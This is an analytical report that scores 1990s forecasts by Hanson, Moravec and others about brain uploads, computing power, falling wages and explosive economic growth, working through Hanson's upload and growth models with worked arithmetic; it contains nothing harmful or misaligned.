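# Scoring the 1990s forecasts of brain uploads, falling wages and faster economic growth

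## The forecasts, their authors and how to score them

During the 1990s a small group of researchers and writers studied what would happen to the economy if machines could do everything a human worker does. The two main routes they saw to such machines were designing an artificial intelligence and copying a human mind into a computer. Robin Hanson, who was moving from AI research into economics, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, explored the consequences furthest. They forecast how cheap computing would become, which kind of machine mind might arrive first, what it would do to wages, and when the world economy might start to grow many times faster. Some of their dates have passed and others fall within the next few years, so a good part of what they wrote can now be checked against what happened.

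### Uploads and other machine minds

An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular brain that behaves as that brain would. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, described how someone might make one. Researchers would first learn enough about the brain's small parts to describe how a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells changes when signals reach it. They would then take a real brain apart, record each part with its state and connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. They would not need to understand how thinking works. Hanson compared this to porting software, since a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding the program, as long as he understands the language it was written in.

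The field still divides along similar lines. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) covers recording brain activity, mapping neurons and their connections (a finished map is a connectome), and building computer models.

In 1994 Hanson pictured people designing and writing an AI from scratch rather than copying a person, which would take a deep understanding of intelligence. Engineers instead make today's leading systems by training a large network on text and other data, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers improve, and they understand only part of the result. Hanson's contrast between software that people understand and software they merely copy therefore no longer separates AI from uploads very neatly. A trained model still isn't an upload, even if it imitates one person's letters perfectly, because nobody measured a brain to make it.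 *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) reserves "emulation" for a program that copies the inner workings behind the behaviour, and uses "simulation" for one that copies only the outward behaviour.

The difference between uploads and AI hardly matters for many economic questions. Hanson's later term, "machine intelligence", covers any machine of either kind that can take a human worker's place.

### Who made the forecasts

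Hanson wrote the 1994 essay after nine years in AI research, which had given him the impression that designing intelligence might be one of the hardest tasks people face, though he noted that many AI researchers disagreed. It appeared in *Extropy*, a magazine with close ties to the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of life extension, nanotechnology and machine minds. By 1998 he held a health-policy fellowship at Berkeley, and by 2000 he was an assistant professor of economics at George Mason University. He kept trying out his ideas on the list. In *Singularity*, posted on 27 September, Hanson (1998) complained that believers in a coming "singularity" had never made clear what they meant by it, and added that an economic argument for one might be worth formalising. Three days later, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) told the list that he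 had formalised such an argument.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) used it for the moment when technology creates minds greater than human ones and the old ways of predicting the future stop working.

Moravec had started earlier than either. In the early 1970s, while trying to get a computer to see in stereo, he decided that the machines of the day were far too slow, and he began to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match a brain. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how his estimate changed over thirty years. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he put it at ten trillion operations a second, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he raised it to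 a hundred trillion.

The forecasters read and criticised one another's work. Hanson thanked both Moravec and Vinge for comments on his 1994 essay. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned Moravec's claim that AI advances as fast as researchers get better hardware, since many researchers believed their programs were limited by a lack of knowledge. Moravec answered that he was better at making up ideas than at fighting for them. Because the forecasters knew one another's work, two forecasts that name the 2020s may rest on the same reasoning, and scoring them as independent could count that reasoning twice.

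### The list

Most of the claims come from the works already named, but Hanson also published several dates for faster growth, based on different arguments. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued from the supply of investment. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a few lines sent to the mailing list in June 1998, he argued from the history of world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. He saw in that history a series of growth modes, which are long periods, such as hunting, farming and industry, each with its own roughly steady growth rate. He set out the idea in full in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he kept revising through 2000. The table uses the May 2000 revision and the abstract of a later one. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) contains the formal model of wages and growth.

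| Author and year | Claim | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Ten trillion operations a second, enough for a humanlike machine, in a $10 million supercomputer and later in a $1,000 computer | Before 2010; by 2030 | Computing keeps improving at its past rate |
| Vinge, 1993 | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | "Within thirty years"; also, not before 2005 or after 2030 | None stated |
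| Vinge, 1993 | Automation replaces higher and higher-level jobs, bringing true technological unemployment | None | The singularity is approaching |
| Hanson, 1994 | Uploads come before human-level AI | None | Designing AI is very hard |
| Hanson, 1994 | Wages fall dramatically while total wealth rises | None | Uploads come first and can copy themselves |
| Moravec, 1998 | A hundred trillion operations a second in cheap machines | 2020s | Computing keeps improving at its present rate |
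| Hanson, June 1998 | The economy enters a mode of very fast growth | About 2150 | Past trends continue |
| Hanson, June 1998 | World product doubles in between one month and four years | Within "50 years or so" | History is a guide |
| Hanson, 1998 | Wages rise while machines do few jobs, and can fall once they do most | None | Machines become cheap and able enough to replace most workers |
| Hanson, 1998 | World product doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years | None | The same |
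| Hanson, 1998 | World product doubles every one to two years | Median around 2025 | Past growth trends continue |
| Hanson, May 2000 | Industry, a mode that doubles output every 6.3 years, becomes the larger part of the economy | 2020 | None stated |
| Hanson, May 2000, and later revision | World product doubles in weeks (May) or days (later) | Within a century | A faster mode is possible and resembles past ones |

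Forecasts with dates are the easiest to judge, provided the author also said what would count as the forecast coming true. Anyone can look up how many operations a second $1,000 buys, but whether a machine has "greater than human intelligence" is much more arguable.

The wage forecasts depend on something else happening first, and they leave open when, or whether, it will. In Hanson's 1998 model, computers become the cheaper way to do one job after another, so there is no single day on which someone invents machine intelligence. This makes it harder to decide whether his condition has been met. A scorer has to find out how many jobs machines can now do, and at what price.

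The title of the 1994 essay also contains a claim about order, that uploads will come before human-level AI. The arrival of either one would settle it, and until then the passing of time doesn't count against it. Hanson hedged this claim too, mostly writing that uploads "may" come first, though he also called the scenario "rather likely".

### Some economics the forecasts use

A machine complements workers when it makes their work more valuable, and substitutes for them when it takes their place. Hanson borrowed the standard example from computer and robotics researchers. Carriages made horses more useful, and then cars replaced them.

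Suppose a bakery makes 400 loaves a day with four bakers and 450 with five. The fifth baker's marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input, is 50 loaves. If the owner earns $4 a loaf after paying for flour, that baker adds $200 a day. The owner won't pay more than that, and if rival bakeries are hiring he can't pay much less, so $200 becomes the going wage for all five.

Now the owner buys a better oven. Five bakers make 600 loaves, and the fifth adds 60 of them, so the wage rises to $240. The oven is a complement to the bakers. A machine that does everything a baker does for $90 a day would be a substitute, and no owner would pay a person much more than $90 for the same work.

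The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers. Before the new oven, the bakery cleared $1,800 a day and paid $1,000 of it in wages, a share of 56%. Afterwards it cleared $2,400 and paid $1,200, a share of 50%. Every baker got a raise even though the labour share fell, so a falling share alone is not evidence that machines are pushing wages down.

Doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For an annual growth rate *g*, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), which at low rates is close to 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. One growing at 30% a year, the rate that the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses to define explosive growth, doubles in about 2.6 years.

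Hanson's 1998 figures need a small correction before they are compared with official statistics. He gave growth with machine intelligence as 45% a year and the doubling time as 18 months, but the formula above gives a doubling time of 22 months for 45% growth. The doubling times differ because his 45% is a continuously compounded rate, for which the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate. That rate is equivalent to growth of about 57% from one year to the next, the measure used in official statistics.

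### Four verdicts, and what a missed date proves

Each forecast gets one of four verdicts: borne out, failed, untested or open. For example, the forecast "if it rains on Saturday, the organisers will cancel the match" is open on Thursday because its date has not passed. If it rains on Saturday, the forecast is borne out if the organisers cancel and has failed if they don't. If Saturday is dry, the forecast is untested because its condition never occurred, and the forecaster deserves neither credit nor blame. A claim that one event will happen before another is also untested until one of them happens.

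Some conditions are themselves forecasts. Moravec's 1998 date assumed that computing would keep improving at the same pace, but he also argued at length that it would, so a slowdown counts against him.

A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, so missing it is only weak evidence against him. Imagine that a sceptic gave the event only a 10% chance by the same date. If the date passes without the event, someone who had trusted the two equally should now give the forecaster's view a weight of about 36% and the sceptic's 64%, which is a real but modest shift. Ten missed medians in a row would be far more damaging if the forecasts were independent, because the chance of that is about one in a thousand, but this group's forecasts were not independent.

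The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures this. It is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event did not happen, a 50% forecast scores 0.5 squared, or 0.25, a 90% forecast scores 0.81, and a 10% forecast scores 0.01. A person who says 50% to everything always gets 0.25, so that score shows no skill and no great error.

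Hardly any of the 1990s forecasts can be given a Brier score, because the forecasters stated so few probabilities. Hanson's median of 2025 is the exception. Vinge wrote that he would be "surprised" by a date outside 2005 to 2030, which a scorer could read as 90% confidence or 70%. If the event doesn't happen in that window, he would score 0.81 on the first reading and 0.49 on the second. Because the score would depend so much on the scorer's guess, forecasts like his get a verdict but no number.

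### Which version counts

Picking forecasts selectively is a bigger danger than bad arithmetic. Hanson's publications from 1998 alone give 2025, the middle of this century and 2150 as dates for faster growth, so an admirer and a critic could each pick a different date and still quote him accurately.

Later accounts of a forecast can also differ from the original. In 2004 Moravec recalled having predicted, in the 1980s, a brain's worth of computing in a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030. *Mind Children* predicted it in a $1,000 machine by 2030, which is a harder target. Readers have also overstated the book's forecast. According to a description on a site of the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, Moravec expected machines to equal people in reasoning, perception and action within forty years, but the book's sentence giving dates for supercomputers and personal computers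 is only about computing power.

A forecast is also hard to prove wrong if its author can reinterpret it years later. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) set out the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. Ten years later, Bostrom added a postscript saying that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and in fact thought the chance by 2033 was below 50%. That may well be what he had meant all along, but nobody reading the paper in 1998 could have known it.

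This report scores each published version of a forecast by its own wording and date. A later restatement counts as a new forecast, since its author could use what they had learned in between. The earlier forecast still counts, and its score doesn't change. If an author published several dates, every date counts, not just the best one, because anyone who names enough years will eventually get close to the right one.

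## Hanson's 1994 argument about uploads

Hanson drafted *If Uploads Come First* over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate school in economics. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), an email exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, he recalled that people who speculated about the future usually knew more physics or biology than social science. He wanted to apply simple economic theory to cheap brain models. Like most economists, he began with a world with little regulation, and he mostly left laws and taxes for later.

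### From hard AI to working uploads

Hanson's argument starts from the guess that designing intelligence is very hard. It requires only that this take longer than building computers as powerful as a brain and learning to copy a brain into them. He pointed out that programmers keep finding better uses for a machine long after it is built, so people in 1994 could get far more out of a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could. Engineers might therefore have computers as powerful as a brain for years without knowing how to program them to think.

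In Hanson's scenario, people keep their jobs during those years. Computers might beat people at many particular tasks and make each worker many times more productive. But as long as output would still fall a lot if people stopped working, most people would still spend much of their time at work, and most wealth would still consist of people's ability to earn. The rest of the argument depends on this, because nobody would pay much for an upload if something cheaper could already do its job.

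Next, researchers have to model the brain's small parts without understanding the whole. Hanson thought a good enough model of each part must exist, because ordinary physics is local and finite and a brain keeps working despite small disturbances. He admitted that the model might be hard to find. A contributor to the Extropians list doubted that researchers could skip so much. bbrown (2000), in *Upload Economics*, agreed with Hanson that much of what goes on in a neuron has nothing to do with computing, but expected that researchers would have to understand all of it before they knew what to leave out. If bbrown is right, copying a brain takes much more understanding than Hanson's comparison with porting software suggests.

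Someone then has to take a real brain apart and record it. Hanson expected a few volunteers even if the process destroyed the original, and he suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after legal death in the hope of later revival. The copy would have to be quite good, because a model with errors in the hormonal control of emotions, for instance, would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

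Finally, the upload has to be able to earn a living. With crude artificial eyes and fingers it might write novels or do mathematics, and with better robotic bodies it could do most other jobs. Once uploads can earn more than they cost, investors have a reason to pay for them. The "dawn" in the paper's subtitle is the day this investment begins.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson worked out the effect on wages by imagining an upload who is a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care either way about having more people like herself around, and she would keep her own job and possessions, so the copy would have to start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. If the copy has to borrow the price of its own hardware, the condition becomes

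wage ≥ minimum living costs + loan repayments.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and clients hire 1,000 of them at that wage. The upload needs $4,000 a year for electricity, repairs and the few comforts she insists on, plus $6,000 a year to repay the loan for her hardware. Her first copy has the same expenses, so it earns $90,000 a year more than it needs, and she makes another. The wage falls as lawyers become less scarce, but the copying continues as long as the wage is above $10,000. When it stops, clients are hiring, say, 40,000 lawyers, forty times as many as before, and human lawyers who can't live on $10,000 a year have left the profession.

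If another upload refuses to make copies for less than $30,000, her refusal doesn't keep the wage up, because copies of the less demanding lawyer take the work. The wage falls to the lowest that any capable upload will accept, provided, as Hanson noted, that there are too many willing uploads for them to agree to keep it high. He also expected copying to favour uploads who value life even when it is hard, so the lowest accepted wage would also fall over time towards bare subsistence.

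The uploads in Hanson's scenario are no cleverer than the people they replace, but they cost much less. Hanson called the lower cost his main point when he corrected Hughes, who had read the paper as saying that superior machine workers would put people out of a job.

Ordinary population growth hasn't had this effect in recent centuries because raising and training a person takes decades, and wealth has grown faster than the number of workers. An upload is ready for work as soon as someone switches it on. The number of uploads could therefore grow as fast as factories could build the hardware, if someone lent the money to buy it.

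Training doesn't protect a trade's wages for long either. In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson put the wage at the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two good uploads to compete for the job. If training one contract lawyer costs $200,000 and there are 40,000 copies, the training adds $5 to each copy's wage.

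Some things would slow the fall in wages. People learn most jobs by working alongside others, and early uploads would enter workplaces set up for human speeds. The first company to make uploads might also own patents or other intellectual property, which Hanson (2000), in *Re: No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, expected to keep wages above the cost of hardware and energy until competitors found substitutes.

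On the list, bbrown objected that Hanson had considered only the supply of labour, although uploads would also spend their wages and so create demand for work. Hanson (2000) answered that the result stayed the same in his formal growth model, which includes that spending. Another objection was that copying an upload would take specialists weeks and cost millions. Hanson replied that scanning a brain is hard, but copying software onto identical hardware is easy.

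### Why total wealth rises

Hanson used "total wealth" to mean the market value of everything that produces income, including land, company shares and the earning power of people and uploads. In the example, each lawyer's pay drops by 90%, but lawyers' combined pay rises from $100 million to $400 million a year. This increase depends on clients wanting many more lawyers at the lower price. If they wanted only 5,000, the total would fall to $50 million.

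Clients gain too, so the case for an overall gain doesn't rest on the lawyers' total pay. Clients save $90 million a year on the 1,000 lawyers they were already hiring. They also get the work of 39,000 more. If that work is worth an average of $20,000 per lawyer to them and costs $10,000, they gain another $390 million. The human lawyers lose at most $100 million.

Hanson (2000), in *Re: Upload Economics*, argued that since the winners gain more than the losers lose, some set of payments would leave everyone better off. Governments usually don't arrange such payments, but people can protect themselves by owning a little of everything. Hanson therefore advised people to put money into mutual funds and real estate, look for ways to sell a share of their future wages, and otherwise save more. In a note, Hanson added that the same strategy is right if AI arrives before uploads.

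Whether investment income can make up for lost wages depends on how much of each a household has to begin with. After a 90% wage cut, a household with $45,000 in wages and $5,000 in investment income would need its investment income to grow about ninefold to break even. A household with $25,000 from each would need its investment income to not quite double. Hanson's reassurance depended on most people holding a similar mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and on a large part of upload wages going to repay those loans. But he had also said that before the transition most wealth would consist of the ability to work. Most people would therefore start out like the first household and would have to change their finances before wages fell. Hughes argued that most people have little confidence that they would come out ahead, and he wanted a guaranteed basic income.

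Hal Finney, who had commented on drafts of the paper, worried about the uploads themselves. In *Re: Upload Economics*, Finney (2000) supposed that every upload would prefer a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to a million copies earning a thousand. Each might still agree to make one or two more copies, and together they would end up with the outcome none of them wanted. Hanson (2000) replied that extra workers do hurt their rivals, but that buyers in a competitive market gain at least as much, so some redistribution would benefit every upload and every human. This reply addresses the total gain, but it helps Finney's uploads only if somebody actually makes the payments.

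### Objections and replies

Hanson (2000) conceded on the list that powerful enough AI could fill the available jobs before anyone made an upload, but he continued to think this unlikely. He gave a reason in the io9 interview. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialties had come toward human ability in twenty years, and they typically said 5% to 10% of the way. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries.

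Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) discussed *The Age of Em*, the book in which Hanson expanded his 1994 argument. The review illustrated how uploads would lower wages with a company that needs a thousand programmers and copies one excellent programmer a thousand times. In a reply, Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson claimed expertise on what would happen if cheap uploads were the next great change, but less on how likely that was.

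People might also refuse to copy themselves. Hanson thought that perhaps most uploads would refuse, but a few willing ones are enough, as in the contract lawyer example. Or owners might copy uploads without asking them. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on his blog, Bet On It, that humans would decide which brains to copy and that most uploads would in effect be slaves. Hanson (2000) had already suggested something similar, guessing that a company spending a billion dollars on its first upload would choose someone "meek", who would accept a modest life and being switched off when necessary. Copying without consent would, if anything, lower human wages further, since an owner would run another copy whenever it earned more than its running costs.

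Hanson expected voters to react more strongly to machine workers than they already did to foreign ones, and he thought governments might ban uploads or restrict copying. He argued that some other country would then develop them, and that even a world government might miss hidden copies. Computers would keep getting cheaper during the delay, so the eventual change would be more sudden and the first few uploads would have a bigger advantage. He preferred to tax uploads and compensate the people who lost out. When Finney predicted that voters would restrict uploads rather than lose their jobs, Hanson (2000) replied in *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over* that much would depend on how diversified people's assets were and how hard other countries would try to stop a country that was getting rich.

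In the debate with Hughes, Hanson gave an example of how much an employer could save by evading a minimum wage for uploads. If an upload's hardware costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100, a business with 10,000 upload employees pays them $1 million a year. Its owner could instead secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check every machine able to run uploads efficiently, in every country. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance, but he hoped that surveillance would become cheap enough for voters to choose it. Hanson's example is a good reason to expect cheating, though a law that stopped most copying could still keep human wages well above $1.

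Another contributor, Robert Bradbury, suggested that environmentalists might persuade customers to prefer services from real people. Hanson (2000) called this crazy, arguing that buyers don't care that much where their goods come from and that no amount of preaching would persuade them when a human cost $50,000 a year and an upload cost $500.

### Claims that a scorer can use

Figures like $500 and $1 a year are illustrations, so they don't count as forecasts. Hanson called the whole scenario "rather likely", which is a strong claim about a sequence of five steps. For all five to have even a 50% chance of happening, each must be about 87% likely given the ones before it.

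The sharp transition is a conditional forecast about the labour market. In 2000 Hanson argued that the cost of making uploads would probably fall gradually, and that this would let copies of the first few dozen people fill nearly all the jobs before most others could afford to upload. He never said how many months or years would count as sharp, so a scorer would have to choose a limit.

Hanson forecast that without human-level AI, most people would still spend much of their time working, however good computers became at particular tasks. This can be checked against employment statistics without waiting for uploads, because human-level AI did not exist when he wrote.

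Hanson wrote in the paper that early uploads would be at a disadvantage without ordinary bodies, and added in a note that "janitorial jobs should be safer longer than programmer jobs". Strictly, this is a forecast about uploads, but his reasoning applies to any machine mind without a good body, so progress in AI can test it. The forecast is only about which job stays safe longer, so it could still be right if both lasted for decades.

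In another note, Hanson wrote that 1994 hardware might well be good enough for a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, "say an A.I. contract lawyer". He didn't say whether he meant a desktop computer or a supercomputer, or how slow the AI could be. Work that takes a modern machine a minute would take almost two years on a machine a million times slower, and the program would still have to fit in the slower machine's memory.

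## The 1998 model of wages and growth with intelligent machines

The contract lawyer example shows how copying could cut wages in one trade, but not how fast the whole economy would grow or why two centuries of machinery had mostly made workers more valuable. Hanson took up both questions in 1998 by adding machine workers to economists' standard growth model.

Hanson revised the paper within weeks. In the first abstract, which he posted on 30 September, growth rises tenfold or more and wages fall as fast as computer prices, with no mention that wages might rise first. *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson's page listing his papers, dates *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* to October, and in that paper's abstract wages rise before they fall. The October paper also adds a model in which growth itself improves technology. Hanson had told another list member, Doug Bailey, on 5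 October that such a model would be interesting to try.

### Machines as workers

The simplest version has one equation for production:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is world product per year and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, including factories, roads and people's education. The exponents measure how much output responds to each input. With α = 0.25, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. The wage equals labour's marginal product, αY/L, which is a quarter of output per worker.

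Hanson included machine intelligence in the labour term by writing L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines that can do whatever a human can. In the model, ordinary computers complement human labour, while machine workers substitute for it by adding to L.

In Hanson's numerical example, the three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of economic models, Trammell and Korinek (2020) restate a simplified form of the model with land as an extra input. The supply of land is fixed, which gives a reason for the diminishing returns.

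People either consume output or turn it into more capital, and investors want each kind of capital to pay the going rate of interest. A computer has to earn more than that, because it loses value as newer ones get cheaper:

yearly earnings = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price

If prices halve every two years, they fall at a continuous rate of about 35% a year. At 6% interest, a computer must then earn about 41% of its price each year.

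Suppose that a machine able to do any job costs $200,000 and that workers earn $50,000 a year. The machine would have to earn $81,000 a year to be worth building, so nobody builds one. In this first regime, U is zero and the wage is αY/H, which rises as fast as output per person.

Once the price drops to about $123,000, the machine needs to earn only $50,000. Investors then build machine workers until the wage is no higher than what a machine has to earn. In this second regime, the wage follows the price of computers. Two years later the wage is $25,000, and two years after that it is $12,500, for both people and machines. As in the 1994 essay, the wage can end up below what a human needs to live on.

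But wages are only one source of income. When a list member, Mike Lorrey, read the paper as predicting poverty for everyone, Hanson replied that his results fitted either of two extremes, in which humans get all the consumption or only as much per head as the machines, depending on who owns the capital. He told another member, Joe Jenkins, that the wage is the same whether machines are slaves or keep their pay, since someone has to recover the cost of building them either way.

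### The arithmetic of 4.3% and 45%

The growth rate of output is the growth rate of technology plus the growth rate of each input times its exponent. Write gY, gA and gH for the growth rates of output, technology and human population, and c for the rate at which computer prices fall. With a constant interest rate, K grows as fast as output. Computers grow faster, at gY + c, because the same spending buys more of them each year. Before machines become workers, labour grows only with population, so

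gY = gA + α gH + β gY + γ (gY + c)

and collecting the gY terms gives

gY = (gA + α gH + γ c) / (1 − β − γ).

Hanson used what he called conservative values: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, population growth of 1.5%, technology growth of 1%, and computer prices that halve every two years, so that c = 0.347. The numerator is 0.01 + 0.00375 + 0.00693, or 0.0207. Dividing by 0.48 gives 0.043, or growth of 4.3% a year, with a doubling time of 16 years. Wages grow at 4.3% minus population growth, or 2.8% a year.

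After the transition, investors can add workers as easily as they add computers, so labour also grows at gY + c. Human population growth drops out, and the formula becomes

gY = (gA + (α + γ) c) / (1 − α − β − γ).

The numerator is now 0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347, or about 0.104. Dividing by 0.23 gives 0.45, which is a growth rate of 45% a year and a doubling time of about 18 months.

The tenfold jump has two causes. In the formulas, the numerator grows fivefold because falling computer prices now help with labour as well as with the 2% that computers handled before. The denominator roughly halves because extra output can now go into making extra workers, who produce still more output.

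The 18-month doubling time after the transition is also the model's most sensitive result. When Hanson raised all three exponents by 20%, and lowered technology growth to keep the first growth rate the same, the doubling time fell to less than six months. In a later version of their survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources below 5%. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, which leaves 23% for everything that people can't produce more of. Scaling them up to leave 5% would cut the doubling time to about three and a half months. His choice of 0.77 was therefore cautious, but 18 months is only one estimate within a very wide range.

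People might also pay extra for some services because a human provides them. If such jobs keep the exponent on human labour at 0.05, growth after the transition is 31% a year and output doubles every 27 months. Human wages then rise with output again, by nearly 30% a year, but from a much lower level. At any given output, workers earn a fifth as much with an exponent of 0.05 as with 0.25. Wages would take between five and six years to recover from that drop.

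Only two inputs in the example need updating. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a 2022 estimate that the price of computing hardware halves about every 2.5 years, which makes c = 0.277. World population growth has slowed since 1998, so the update uses a round 1%. An error in this figure hardly matters, because population growth doesn't affect the second growth rate, and even zero population growth would lower the first only to 3.2%.

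| Case | Growth before | Growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's example | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| All three exponents 20% higher | 4.3% | about 150% | under 6 months |
| Some jobs only humans can do | 4.3% | 31% | 27 months |
| Prices halve every 2.5 years, population grows 1% | 3.8% | 37% | 23 months |

In the updated example, growth still rises about tenfold. By this formula, year-over-year growth would stay above 30% as long as prices halved at least every 3.7 years.

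Hardware prices may be too narrow a measure, since employers care about the price of getting a job done. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson, who estimate that the computing needed for many AI abilities has roughly halved each year. If that continued while hardware kept getting cheaper, the price of machine work would halve about every nine months, and the economy would double every seven months after the transition.

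### One job after another

In the simplest model, machines become able to replace everyone at the same moment. Hanson thought this unrealistic, so his second model has a continuous range of job types, ordered from the smallest human advantage over computers to the largest. The advantage, a, is the number of computers needed to match one person at that job.

Suppose a person costs an employer five times as much as a computer. Computers then get every job where one person does the work of fewer than five computers, and people get the rest. At the border job, which Hanson called b, a person costs the same as the computers needed to do the same work. If b is 0.25, computers do a quarter of job types. As computers get cheaper relative to people, b rises and computers take over more types of job. A computer substitutes for the person whose job it takes, but it complements everyone in the remaining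 jobs, because each job done well makes the others more valuable.

The human wage equals a computer's earnings times the human advantage in the border job. It is also proportional to output per person times the fraction of job types that people still do, because every job type earns the same share of income in this model.

Hanson used this to show how fast the change could be. In his example, the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th. Over four years, computer prices fall to a quarter of their starting level while the advantage at the border triples, so the first method puts wages at three quarters of where they started. Meanwhile, the share of job types done by people falls by two thirds, from 75% to 25%. For the second method to give the same wage, output per person must grow to 2.25 times its starting level, or 22% a year, which is the rate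 Hanson gave.

So wages fall by a quarter over four years while output per person more than doubles. Wages would fall further if growth were slower. If output per person rose at only 2.8% a year, the border would take about six years to move the same distance, and wages would fall by about 60%.

The factor of three is only an illustration, but the speed of the move depends heavily on it. If people's advantage over computers were a hundred times greater at the 75th-percentile job than at the 25th, the move would take about 15 years at the same 2.8% growth. The timing therefore depends as much on how unevenly machine ability is spread across jobs as on the price of computing.

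A third model separates hardware from software and raw labour from education. It again has a single border job, and Hanson's conclusions about wages and growth still hold.

### What happens before the transition

As long as computers do few jobs, wages rise, growth stays at its familiar rate and automation spreads slowly. If computers go from 10% to 20% of job types over ten years, and output per person grows 2.8% a year, then output per person rises 32% in total and wages rise 18%. As in the bakery with the new oven, pay rises while the labour share falls.

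In a variation of the model where people choose their own hours, Hanson found that the fraction of time they spend working stays constant until wages become very small compared with other income, and then falls.

A scorer can check these forecasts, but rising wages alone are weak evidence for the model. Wages also rise in a growth model without machine workers, since the two models are identical as long as U is zero. A falling labour share and a growing list of jobs done by computers are better evidence, though the falling labour share could have other causes. If wages fell while output per person rose quickly, that would be much stronger evidence that the second regime had begun.

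The model contains no dates for these changes (the 2025 median comes from Hanson's separate study of economic history), but it can be used to estimate how long an overpriced machine worker would take to become worth hiring. With wages rising at 2.8% a year and computer prices halving every two years, a machine that costs ten times too much becomes worth hiring in about six years, and one that costs a thousand times too much in about eighteen.

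### Testing the assumptions

Hanson assumed that investors could produce new capital instantly and that it never wore out. If capital wore out at a constant rate, machines would have to earn more, so machine workers would take longer to pay for themselves, but both growth formulas would stay the same.

Instant production is a bigger assumption. In the example, the machine workforce grows by about 80% a year, doubling every ten months. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about that fast for six years, but they also put spending on information-processing equipment at under 2% of US output. Keeping up that pace would be much harder once machine workers made up a large part of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu tested delays in a similar model and found that a lag of a few years between investing in machines and having them working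 lowers growth only slightly.

Hanson suggested, as one possibility, investors who care about percentage changes in consumption and discount the future at a steady rate. If that rate is 2% a year, growth of 45% goes with an interest rate of about 47%, and investors put roughly three quarters of all output into new capital, up from just over a third before. The higher interest rate also means that each machine has to earn more. Between the two steady states, this roughly doubles the wage at any given computer price, which would delay the fall in wages by about two years. If people insisted on consuming more, the economy would be smaller at each date but would grow at the same rate in the long run.

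The model also takes technological progress as given, however fast the economy grows. Hanson told Bailey he did this to avoid being accused of having "cooked" his speedup, since models where growth feeds back into technology easily produce large changes. His later variation adds this feedback by having technology improve with experience, and he chose the settings to reproduce the original 16-year doubling time. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. In the main model, the change to 0.241 only cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 14. A forecast this sensitive to a change of one percentage point in the exponent isn't much use, and Hanson was right to keep this version as a side example.

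Machines that do research could link growth to technology more directly. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research but not production might have a modest long-run effect. Using one estimate of how quickly new ideas get harder to find, they calculate that technology's long-run growth rate would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Automating both research and production could make growth accelerate without limit if no other bottleneck appeared.

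Hanson acknowledged that he had left out new kinds of jobs. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Writing instructions for an AI, for example, involves deciding what you want, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If machines can already do each of these tasks, combining them into a new job doesn't protect workers. Trammell and Korinek largely agree, but warn that counting only today's tasks may understate how far away full automation is, because new and often harder tasks keep appearing. New jobs can therefore delay full automation for a long time, but they keep wages up permanently only if they require something machines can't do or something customers want from a person.

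As in 1994, Hanson left politics for later. Hanson told Jenkins that people could discuss interventions once they knew what would happen without any.

### What recent models change

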